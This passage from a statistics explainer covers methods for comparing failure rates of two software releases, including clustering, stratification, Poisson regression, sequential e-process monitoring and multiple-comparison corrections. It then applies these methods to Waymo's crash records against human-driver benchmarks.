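The negative binomial model assumes that the rates follow a gamma distribution, which may be wrong. *A simulation study comparing likelihood and non-likelihood approaches* (2008) generated overdispersed counts using three distributions of the underlying rate. Quasi-likelihood, the approach behind quasi-Poisson, produced too many false positives, and the problem grew with overdispersion. The gamma-based method had about the right false-positive rate when the rates were gamma-distributed, but produced too many false positives with the other two distributions.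 The robust "sandwich" estimator kept the false-positive rate close to 5% throughout. It estimates variation from the scatter of the observed counts around their predicted values, without assuming a formula for the variance. This requires a good number of independent windows or customers, so the estimator would be unreliable for a handful of outages.

None of these methods can work from the two totals alone, because 6 and 9 contain no information about whether the failures came in clusters. Perktold notes that the functions in statsmodels take only total counts and exposures, so the user has to estimate the dispersion from the original data and supply it.

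### Resampling whole clusters

The company can also keep the records but treat each cluster as a unit. Suppose B's nine records came from three outages, with 7, 1 and 1 records, and A's six came from five outages, with 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If the releases have the same outage rate and the same distribution of outage sizes, each of the eight outages had a one-in-three chance of being B's, whatever its size. The p-value is the chance that a random assignment of whole outages would give B nine or more records.

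B can have nine or more records only if the outage with seven records is B's, because the other seven outages have only eight records between them. The probability that this outage is B's is 1/3. B then needs at least two more records from the other outages, which has a probability of 0.77. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a p-value of 0.26.

If the company counts outages instead, B has three of the eight, and the p-value is 0.53. This tests whether B has outages more often, while the resampling test also accounts for their size. With many clusters, the company could use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters with replacement and recalculates the ratio each time, but with only eight, the exact calculation is safer.

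### When the two systems do different work

A difference in workload can produce a large ratio between two equally reliable systems even if every failure is independent. Suppose that A and B both fail 0.1 times per 1,000 hours on easy work and once per 1,000 hours on hard work. A spends 18,000 hours on easy work and 2,000 on hard work, while B spends 2,000 hours on easy work and 8,000 on hard work. The expected number of failures is

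A: 1.8 + 2 = 3.8 in 20,000 hours

B: 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 in 10,000 hours

B's overall failure rate is 4.3 times A's, although the two systems fail at the same rate on each kind of work. With these exposures, the exact conditional test at the 5% level would wrongly indicate that B is worse about 72% of the time. More data would make this error more likely, as it does when detection is unequal.

The company can avoid the problem by comparing the releases separately within each kind of work, or stratum. Suppose that the 15 observed failures divide as follows:

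| | Hours of A | Failures of A | Hours of B | Failures of B | B's share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy work | 18,000 | 3 | 2,000 | 0 | 10% |
| Hard work | 2,000 | 3 | 8,000 | 9 | 80% |

B's overall failure rate is three times A's, but B's rate is lower than A's on both easy and hard work. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

### The stratified conditional test

The argument behind the conditional binomial test applies within each stratum. If the releases are equally reliable on each kind of work, each of the 12 hard-work failures had an 80% chance of coming from B, and each of the three easy-work failures had a 10% chance. This holds even if hard and easy work have very different failure rates, because the common rate cancels separately in each stratum.

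The test adds up B's failures across strata and compares the sum with its distribution under the null hypothesis. B's expected number of failures is 3 × 0.1 + 12 × 0.8 = 9.9, slightly more than the 9 observed. The p-value is

Σ C(3, i) 0.1^i 0.9^(3−i) × C(12, j) 0.8^j 0.2^(12−j), over all i and j with i + j ≥ 9

which is 0.83, compared with 0.031 for the test that ignored the workload. The apparent evidence against B came entirely from its harder work.

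If one stratum's ratio is above 1 and the other's is below 1, the differences can cancel in the sum, so the company should also look at the separate rates. With so few failures, though, it will rarely be able to show that the ratios differ.

### Poisson regression

With several kinds of work, programming languages and customers, the strata soon become too small. Poisson regression handles this by modelling the logarithm of the expected count:

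ln(expected failures) = ln(hours) + a + b × (1 for B, 0 for A) + c × (1 for hard work, 0 for easy)

The term ln(hours) is an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the hours doubles the expected failures. The rate ratio for B, holding the kind of work constant, is e^b. In R, the company would fit the model to the four rows of data with `glm(failures ~ release + work + offset(log(hours)), family = poisson)`.

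The estimated ratio is 0.68, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.20 to 2.3. B no longer appears worse than A, but it could still fail twice as often. The standard error of b is 0.63, up from 0.53 for the log ratio before adjustment, because the workloads overlap so little. The comparison on hard work depends mostly on A's three failures in 2,000 hours.

The model assumes that B multiplies the failure rate by the same factor on every kind of work. It can include more variables, but 15 failures are too few to estimate the effects of many. It also assumes Poisson counts, so the company may still need the quasi-Poisson or sandwich correction. Adding the right variables can reduce overdispersion, since differences between customers' workloads are one reason failure rates vary.

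### Reweighting to a target workload

Sometimes the company wants to know how B would perform on a particular mix of work, such as A's. Li and colleagues address a similar problem, in which testers try a system on different tasks from those it will handle after release. They weight each observation by its task type's share of the target workload, divided by that type's share of the test. Their method requires these ratios to be known and bounded.

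A's work was 90% easy and 10% hard, while B's was 20% easy and 80% hard. We can estimate B's failure rate on A's mix by weighting each of B's failures on hard work by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and each on easy work by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The weights of B's nine hard-work failures add up to 1.1, so its estimated rate is 1.1 per 10,000 hours, compared with 3 for A.

This estimate is fragile, because one failure by B on easy work would have raised it from 1.1 to 5.6. The weighted count, like a severity-weighted total, is unsuitable for a Poisson test.

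### What adjustment can't fix

Stratification and regression correct only for differences the company has measured. If B's "hard" tasks were harder than A's, some of the difference in difficulty would remain. The company has to label difficulty from the request alone, because a task that ended in failure tends to look hard in retrospect. It should also avoid adjusting for anything the release affects, such as the number of retries. If B fails more often because it needs more retries, comparing only tasks with equal numbers of retries would hide the fault.

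If A did only easy work and B did only hard work, the stratified test would provide no information about which was more reliable, because every failure on easy work would be A's and every failure on hard work would be B's, however reliable the releases were. A regression could compare them only by assuming how much harder the hard work was.

Random assignment avoids most of these problems because it balances unmeasured differences on average. Pandey and colleagues describe test environments at Azure that run synthetic workloads, designed to resemble customers' workloads, on machines with and without a software change. A company with two releases could instead send each incoming task to A or B at random. If it assigns whole customers, which may be easier to manage, it should also treat the customer as the unit when resampling or estimating variance, because one customer's failures often share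 a cause.

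## Repeated checks and many comparisons

A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time if the company runs it once, at a point chosen in advance. But engineers watching a live deployment usually look at the counts every morning and want to act on the first bad sign. If they withdraw B the first time the p-value falls to 5%, a good release has many chances to be withdrawn by mistake.

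Suppose the company runs the releases side by side, with two copies of A for every copy of B, so that B always has a third of the exposure. Over the first 15 failures, the exact conditional test rejects equal failure rates at the 5% level whenever B has at least three more failures than A: 3 to 0, 4 to 1 and so on up to 9 to 6. If the releases are equally reliable, a single test at the 15th failure wrongly rejects 3.1% of the time, but testing after every failure up to the 15th raises the chance of at least one wrong rejection to 10.8%.

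Longer monitoring makes the problem worse. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the overall false-positive rate for two-sided tests at the 5% level, repeated at equal intervals as the data accumulate:

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With no limit on the number of tests, the chance is 100%.

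### Planning the checks in advance

Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter significance level at each. Five checks at 1.58%, or ten at 1.06%, give an overall false positive rate of 5%. These levels can be less strict than 5% divided by the number of checks because successive tests share most of their data.

Pocock uses a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma to show how correcting for repeated analyses makes significance harder to reach. At the last of five analyses, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 4%, which would have been significant in a trial with one analysis but was above the 1.58% level required with five.

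Pocock's levels come from a normal approximation, but with few failures the company can calculate a rule exactly. If it will stop at the 15th failure at the latest, it can raise the alarm when B is four failures ahead instead of three. The overall false-positive rate is then 4.7%. If B's true rate is three times A's, the rule has a 57% chance of detecting this, compared with 61% for a single test at the end. The company has to keep to the 15-failure limit, because if it went on indefinitely, an equally reliable B would eventually be four ahead 6.25% of the time.

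### A ratio that can be checked at any time

The conditional test relies on each failure having a one-in-three chance of being B's when the rates are equal. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, use the fact that this also holds for the next failure, whatever has happened so far. The failure rates may change over time, as long as both change by the same factor. For example, if both rates double on a busy Monday, the next failure still has a one-in-three chance of being B's.

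If B's rate is three times A's, that chance is 60%. A failure of B is therefore 0.6/0.333 = 1.8 times as probable under a ratio of 3 as under equal rates, and a failure of A is 0.4/0.667 = 0.6 times as probable. The company starts with a likelihood ratio of 1, multiplies it by 1.8 or 0.6 after each failure, and raises the alarm if it reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. After 9 failures of B and 6 of A, the ratio is

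1.8^9 × 0.6^6 = 9.3

This is not enough for an alarm. Two more failures of B in a row would take the ratio to 30. The order of the failures can affect the decision, although it does not affect the final ratio. If B's first six failures had come before any of A's, the ratio would have reached 34 and the company would have stopped there.

The threshold works because the average multiplier under equal rates is 1/3 × 1.8 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 1. The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. If the gambler stops on reaching $20 or at a deadline, whichever comes first, the average amount at that point is still $1. If the gambler reached $20 more than 5% of the time, those wins alone would bring the average above $1, because the gambler's money never falls below zero. So the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however late the deadline. This is Ville's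 inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

If B is more reliable than A, the bets are worse than fair and the limit still holds. *Likelihood-Ratio E-Value Monitoring for Benchmark-Based Decisions in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* (2026) uses the same property to compare a drug's response rate with a benchmark. Statisticians call methods with this guarantee "anytime-valid" and a running ratio of this kind an "e-process".

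The guarantee still holds only if failures are independent. If one outage of B was recorded as three failures, it would multiply the ratio by 5.8, and two such outages in a row would set off the alarm.

### What the freedom to stop costs

The table compares four rules for a trial that ends at the 15th failure at the latest.

| Rule | False alarms if R = 1 | Detections if R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One exact test at the 15th failure | 3.1% | 61% |
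| Exact test at 5% after every failure | 10.8% | 72% |
| Alarm when B is four failures ahead | 4.7% | 57% |
| Alarm when the ratio reaches 20 | 2.0% | 47% |

The running ratio has the least power because it reserves some of its allowed false-positive rate for checks after the 15th failure. Even with unlimited monitoring, its false-positive rate is only about 4%, since the ratio usually jumps past 20 instead of landing exactly on it. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) explains that the 1/α threshold is conservative because it has to work for every e-process, and proposes sharper thresholds. The four-ahead rule gains power similarly, because its cutoff is calculated for one null hypothesis and one stopping point.

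In return, the company can stop early when B is much worse than A and continue when the result is unclear. If B's rate is ten times A's, the ratio reaches 20 after about 8 failures on average. If B's rate is three times A's, this takes about 22 failures on average, and the chance of an alarm by the 30th failure is 80%, compared with 90% for a single test at 30 failures.

The company must also choose which rate ratio to bet on. With a bet on R = 3, the running ratio tends to fall if the true R is below about 1.7, so the test could easily miss a 50% increase however long it ran. Lindon and Malek avoid this by averaging the likelihood ratio over many possible values. Their test eventually detects any difference, but its evidence builds more slowly than with a single well-chosen bet. Giving equal weight to every possible share of failures for B lowers the 9.3 to 2.8. Restricting the average to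 shares above one third, where B is worse, gives 4.1.

A long period of equal failure rates can also delay detection of a later change. After 30 failures at equal rates, the ratio would typically be about 0.013. If B's failure rate then tripled, the ratio would take about 50 more failures to reach 20. The company could instead start a new ratio at a chosen date. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), a paper on monitoring the calibration of deployed models, defines its e-processes from a chosen starting time. But each new start adds another chance, of up to 5%, of a false alarm.

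The company can also use this ratio to decide when to stop monitoring. In *Likelihood-Ratio E-Value Monitoring*, a trial ends for futility when the inverse ratio reaches 1/β. If the company accepts a 20% chance of clearing a release with R = 3, it can stop when the ratio falls to 0.2. Four failures of A before any of B would be enough to reach that threshold.

### When the exposure share changes

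Companies often give a new release to a few users first and then expand it. If B has a share q of the running agents when a failure occurs, and the bet is on a ratio of R, the multipliers are

R / (1 − q + Rq) for a failure of B

1 / (1 − q + Rq) for a failure of A

For q = 1/3 and R = 3, the multiplier is 1.8 for a failure of B and 0.6 for a failure of A. When B has 1% of the agents, the multipliers are 2.94 and 0.98, because few failures would then come from B if the rates were equal. At 50% they are 1.5 and 0.5. Under equal rates the average multiplier is 1 whatever B's share, so the 5% limit still holds. The company may even slow the rollout in response to earlier failures, provided it sets each share before the next failure occurs.

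If A had retired before B started, q would be 1 and every multiplier would be 1, so the ratio would never change. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) builds a test from each system's own count, which the company could adapt to this case. The test also gives intervals, valid at all times, for both expected counts and for their difference. Lindon and Kallus prove that its evidence eventually grows as fast as that of the next-failure test, but it can be very weak when there are few failures. Adapted to A's and B's exposures, with the setting used in one of the paper's illustrations, it gives about 0.7, below its starting value of 1.

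### Sequential tests at Netflix

Netflix tests new software on a random group of users while a control group keeps the existing version, a practice called canary testing. Its earlier tool used tests designed to run once, but developers ran them repeatedly to catch problems early. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated this with 100 pairs of independent data streams, where both streams in a pair had the same distribution. They tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per stream. Two standard tests at the 5% level gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 simulations, while the sequential test gave none.

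The Netflix test puts a confidence band around the whole distribution of a measurement for each version and raises an alarm when the bands separate. The bands are wide enough to hold at every sample size simultaneously. Netflix wanted to compare whole distributions because a bug can make the slowest streams much slower without changing the average. For events such as errors, the test compares the waiting times between them. The test can also end without an alarm once the bands show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer chose.

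In one real test, the new version increased the delay before a video started, and the p-value fell below 1% after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some videos from playing, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

Netflix could detect these problems quickly because it records a huge number of video starts. The method could not detect a difference from the company's 15 failures, because the formula for the width of the bands implies that each version needs at least 30 waiting times before the test can reject at the 5% level, even if the two distributions do not overlap at all. The method also assumes that the distribution of waiting times stays the same during the test, which is doubtful when events are so rare that the test lasts for days.

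For changing rates, Lindon and colleagues suggest the next-event test. Lindon and Malek report that this test detected a bug affecting about 60% of devices at a streaming company in less than a second. A streaming company now uses the later test by Lindon and Kallus to monitor all its active experiments. In one experiment, a code rewrite intended to reduce playback errors caused crashes instead, and the test almost immediately detected the resulting rise in support calls.

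### Recent work on rare events

Medical trials are closer to the company's situation because serious harms are often rare. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) reanalyses a 1965 trial in which 7 of 100 patients died in one group and 1 of 100 in another. The e-process peaked at 15.3, well below the 40 needed at the 2.5% level. The ordinary conditional test also misses that level, with a one-sided p-value of 3.5% for a 7 to 1 split, so the result is not fully explained by the conservatism of anytime-valid methods, which the paper uses it to illustrate. The 15.3 may also be too favourable, since the observed death rates were used in choosing the bet.

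Wang and Boukai (2025), in *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data*, also condition on the number of harmful events, but they calculate the probability that the two treatments are equally risky. They argue that this probability does not depend on why the trial stopped. If the company initially considered it equally likely that the rates were equal or that B was worse, and in the second case gave equal weight to every value of B's share of the failures above one third, the probability of equal rates after the 15 failures would be 1/(1 + 4.1), or about 20%.

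Their standard test rejects equal rates whenever the probability of equality is below 50%. This rule is unsafe for continuous monitoring if the company wants to limit false alarms. With the same prior, if the first failure came from B, the odds would be 2 to 1 against equal rates, so the company would reject a third of all equally reliable releases at the first failure.

### Many comparisons at once

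Comparing the releases on many kinds of failure also creates extra chances for a false alarm. If the company runs 20 independent tests and each has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

On average, one of the 20 tests will be significant by chance. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* gives the example of comparing 20 genes between patients and healthy people. The exact test produces somewhat fewer false alarms because it is conservative. With 15 failures of each kind, its actual false alarm rate is 3.1% per test, which gives a 47% chance of at least one false alarm across the 20 tests.

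The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests needs a p-value of 0.25% or less. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most 5%, the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the tests are independent. But with 15 failures, B must have at least 11 of them, instead of 9, for the difference to be significant, and the chance of missing a threefold difference rises from 39% to 78%. Reaching 80% power would require about 42 failures of each kind instead of 20, by the usual normal approximation.

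The false-discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, counting this share as zero when there are no alarms. To keep it at or below 5% with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the company sorts its 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with k × 0.05/20. It finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this limit and rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose the five smallest are:

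| Rank (k) | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

If the other 15 p-values are all above 5%, the company would flag five kinds of failure without a correction, one with Bonferroni and four with Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg misses fewer real differences than Bonferroni because it allows a few false alarms among many real differences. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. It suits a list of problems for engineers to investigate, while Bonferroni is better when a single false alarm would do serious harm, as in a public accusation.

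The corrections also work with continuous monitoring. For 20 running ratios, Bonferroni raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 400. If the bet is on R = 3 and the true ratio is 3, reaching the higher threshold takes about 42 failures on average instead of 22.

### Ranking machines by p-value

Azure's engineers want to know which of their many machines to investigate first, which involves far more than 20 comparisons. Pandey and colleagues explain why ranking machines by raw interruption rate is unstable. At the fleet's average rate of about 10 interruptions per 100 machine-years, a physical machine with only 100 virtual-machine days of use has about a 97% chance of no interruptions, which gives it a rate of zero. A single interruption gives it a rate of 365 per 100 machine-years. The top of the list would therefore consist largely of machines that had one interruption by chance.

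Azure instead compares each small group with the whole fleet and ranks the groups by p-value. This accounts for how little a single interruption proves, but it favours groups with more exposure. The invented groups below show this effect. Their expected counts are based on the fleet's average rate, which is assumed to be known.

| Virtual-machine days | Interruptions | Expected | Observed ratio | p-value | Adjusted ratio |
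|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.027 | 36.5 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 329 | 274 | 1.2 | 0.07% | 1.2 |

The largest group has the smallest p-value, although its failure rate is only 20% above average. The middle group probably has a higher failure rate, but it has too little exposure to produce such a small p-value.

The last column estimates the ratio of each group's true rate to the fleet's, assuming that true rates vary between groups according to a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of half the mean. For a group with n interruptions where the fleet's rate predicts m, the estimate is (4 + n)/(4 + m). The single machine's ratio falls from 36.5 to 1.2, because one interruption is weak evidence, and the middle group now ranks first. Azure could estimate the spread of true rates from its own records.

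Ranking by p-value is reasonable for finding groups whose rates are almost certainly above average, but the adjusted ratio is better for finding the least reliable hardware. If engineers can repair a whole group at once, they might instead rank by the number of excess interruptions, which is about 1, 5 and 55 for the three groups. The largest group comes first again, this time because repairing it would spare customers the most interruptions.

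## Applying the test to driverless-car crash records

Waymo publishes crash reports and mileage for its driverless cars, so outsiders can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers, using the same steps as for releases A and B. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) makes this comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It reports 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas.

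### Which crashes count

Until June 2025, US rules required robotaxi companies to report any physical contact. One report described a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and they fail to report more than half of all crashes. Comparing the two sets of records directly would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

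Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because General Motors filed its own report for every crash of its subsidiary Cruise. Removing these left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that weren't crashes. They also dropped two that had too little detail to judge, which left 736.

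For each of these, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. A crash with an airbag deployment always counted, but one after which someone complained of pain but left the scene usually did not. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They classed 80 incidents as reportable and 79 as "maybe", and counted both groups, for a total of 159, or 22% of the 736. Waymo had 89 of the 159, including 64 with no driver in the car.

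The choice of definition affects the result far more than chance does:

| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Ratio to human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Reportable or maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| All 372 | 372 | 7.4 | 1.8 |

The last row counts every Waymo collision, however minor, but only the human crashes that were reported to the police, so the comparison is unfair. But the middle row depends on judgements by people who knew they were reading about robotaxis. The ratio would rise to 1 if they were wrong about 139 of the 308 incidents they considered minor.

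As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the reportable incidents, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. They concluded that their method probably overstates how many robotaxi crashes people would report, but they did not account for the size of the last group. Sixteen percent of its 577 incidents is 92, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. Applying the same percentages to Waymo's driverless incidents gives about 83 crashes and a ratio of 0.41, so the correction would be modest.

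### Matching the miles

Waymo's cars drove 49.957 million driverless miles in the study period. For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues used government mileage estimates for the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, which came to about 222 billion miles. They excluded human drivers' miles and crashes on freeways, where Waymo was not yet driving without a human.

The human benchmark must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A robotaxi fleet's record is like a single driver's, because it includes every crash involving one of its cars but none of the other vehicles' miles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash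 rate as the benchmark would make a robotaxi fleet look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

### The p-value and the interval

The human count was 901,525. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced

901,525 / 221,992 × 49.957 = 202.9 crashes

where both mileages are in millions. Waymo had 64.

In the conditional binomial test, the total is 901,589 crashes and Waymo's share of the miles is 0.0225%. If the rates were equal, the chance of Waymo having 64 or fewer of those crashes would be about 4 × 10^(−30).

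A binomial with so many trials and such a small probability is almost exactly Poisson. We can therefore treat the human rate as known and run a one-sample Poisson test:

p-value = Σ e^(−202.9) 202.9^k / k!, for k from 0 to 64

This also gives 4 × 10^(−30), and the two results differ by about 1%. The standard deviation of the human count is roughly 0.1% of its value, compared with 12.5% for Waymo's 64, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's count. Human crashes violate the Poisson model because a collision usually adds two drivers to the count at once, but there are so many crashes that this makes no practical difference.

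The p-value of 10^(−30) is not literally believable, because an error in the definitions or the mileage is far more likely than that. A confidence interval is more useful. The exact 95% limits for the mean of a Poisson count of 64 are 49.3 and 81.7. Dividing them by 202.9 gives a ratio between 0.24 and 0.40, so Waymo's crash rate was 60% to 76% lower than the human rate. If crashes were clustered enough to double the variance of Waymo's count, the interval would widen only to about 0.22 to 0.45.

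Teoh and colleagues report an interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the Wald formula. The Wald and exact methods agree well at 64 crashes but not at one. Waymo had one crash into a fixed object, compared with 6.5 expected at the human rate. The published interval for that ratio is 0.02 to 1.09, which includes 1, but the exact interval is 0.004 to 0.86, which excludes it. Because the same table covers about a dozen crash types, neither result is strong evidence on its own.

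The study's zero counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but only 1.1 were expected at the human rate, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none 33% of the time. Rear-end collisions provide more evidence. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times, compared with about 22 of each expected at the human rate. Most of the reduction in these collisions came from Waymo's cars hitting the vehicle in front less often.

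### City by city

| | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Expected at human rate | Ratio | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 131 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 38 | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.96 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 21 | 0.29 | 0.11 to 0.63 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.04 | 0.13 to 3.7 |

The Austin result is very weak evidence about Waymo's safety there. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo's crash rate in Austin as 4% higher than the human rate (3% in the paper's text, because of rounding). With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

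The expected counts for the four cities add up to 192, compared with 203 using the pooled human rate. The pooled rate gives Los Angeles too much weight because the city has 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Stratifying by city raises the overall ratio slightly, from 0.32 to 0.33.

Matching by year as well brings the expected total to 206 and the ratio to 0.31, but it weakens the San Francisco result. The human crash rate there fell from 2.7 per million miles in 2023 to 2.0 in 2024, when Waymo drove 84% of its San Francisco miles. The city's expected count drops to 34 and its ratio rises to 0.73, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.08, so its data no longer show a clear difference. Teoh and colleagues warn that the mileage estimates for San Francisco and Phoenix changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of a data error, so it's hard to know which calculation to trust.

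### Waymo's own comparisons

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles. It groups crashes into eleven types and uses human benchmarks built from police reports and state mileage data. Waymo now applies the same general method to 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June 2026.

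Waymo compares outcomes that appear in both sets of records, so it doesn't have to judge which crashes a person would report. An "any-injury" crash is one in which anyone was reportedly hurt, whether or not they were in the Waymo car. An "airbag" crash is one in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. A "serious injury or worse" crash is one for which a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences on Waymo's page, and the intervals are exact Poisson intervals.

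| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

Waymo calculates its intervals for the percentage reduction with the Clopper-Pearson method, which also gave the exact interval for releases A and B.

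These reductions are larger than the 68% that IIHS found, partly because Waymo and IIHS use different human benchmarks. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, which raises the human injury rate by almost half. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. IIHS makes neither adjustment, and its San Francisco benchmark covers the wider urban area, including Oakland. As a result, Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, compared with 1.28 for IIHS.

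To see how much this matters, we can apply the IIHS injury rates to Waymo's latest mileage:

| | Waymo injury crashes | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Expected, IIHS rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 52 | 180 | 125 |
| San Francisco | 55 | 553 | 106 |
| Los Angeles | 58 | 167 | 117 |
| Austin | 11 | 68 | 30 |
| Total | 176 | 968 | 378 |

If the human benchmark includes only police-recorded injuries, Waymo's injury-crash rate is 53% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower. This comparison is deliberately unfavorable to Waymo, because it counts every alleged injury in Waymo's crashes. It suggests that Waymo's rate really is lower, but that the size of the difference depends heavily on the benchmark. In Austin, where the two crashes in the IIHS study were too few to support a conclusion, there is now a clear reduction with either benchmark.

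### Objections to the comparison

Waymo reports its own crashes, so it could be missing or withholding some. Waymo replies that reporting is compulsory, that regulators can investigate gaps, and that its sensors detect even light contact. If the human records were complete, Waymo would have to leave out about two-thirds of its police-reportable crashes for a true ratio of 1 to look like 0.32. The human records miss many crashes, so Waymo would have to leave out an even larger share.

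Another complaint is that Waymo's peer-reviewed papers come from the company itself. The IIHS study is more independent because its authors sorted the crashes themselves and used a different benchmark, but it still relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. Two of its three authors had also helped write a checklist for such studies with several researchers who wrote Waymo's papers. Even so, the mileage would have to be overstated more than threefold to account for the result.

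Critics also object to comparing Waymo with the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that the comparison measures the effect of replacing the driving that actually happens, and that nobody publishes suitable crash and mileage data for sober drivers or for taxis. Both replies are reasonable, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a professional driver needs a comparison with professional drivers. If professional drivers crashed a third less often than average, the expected count in the IIHS study would fall from 203 to 135, still more than twice Waymo's 64.

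Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 81% of the crashes involving them caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

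Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, object to using crashes as the outcome. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, they argue that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger without the car hitting anything. A lower crash rate doesn't answer that objection, because such failures have to be defined and counted separately.

### Earlier and later Waymo cars

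Waymo's record allows a comparison similar to the one between releases A and B. Waymo does not publish results by software release, partly because smaller samples would have less statistical power, but its crashes can be divided into an earlier and a later period. Its explanation of statistical power cites 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, which can serve as the earlier count. The latest figures imply a total of 80 in 271.3 million miles, which leaves 46 in the later 200.2 million miles.

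The earlier period had 26% of the miles, so at a constant rate it should have had about 21 of the 80 crashes. It had 34. The conditional binomial test gives

Σ C(80, j) × 0.262^j × 0.738^(80−j) = 0.001, for j from 34 to 80

The later rate was 0.48 times the earlier one, with an exact 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.77. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars now have fewer airbag crashes per mile than before. The human benchmark fell only from 1.65 to 1.61 per million miles, so a move to easier streets is unlikely to be the main reason. The test can't separate the effects of new software, new hardware, and better choices about where to stop, and Waymo sometimes revises its methods between updates.

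The crash rate also fell in the IIHS data, but the counts are too small to confirm a real decline. Waymo had 16 police-reportable crashes in 9.1 million miles in 2023 and 47 in 40.0 million in 2024. The one-sided p-value for a fall in the rate is 11%.

### Waymo and Tesla

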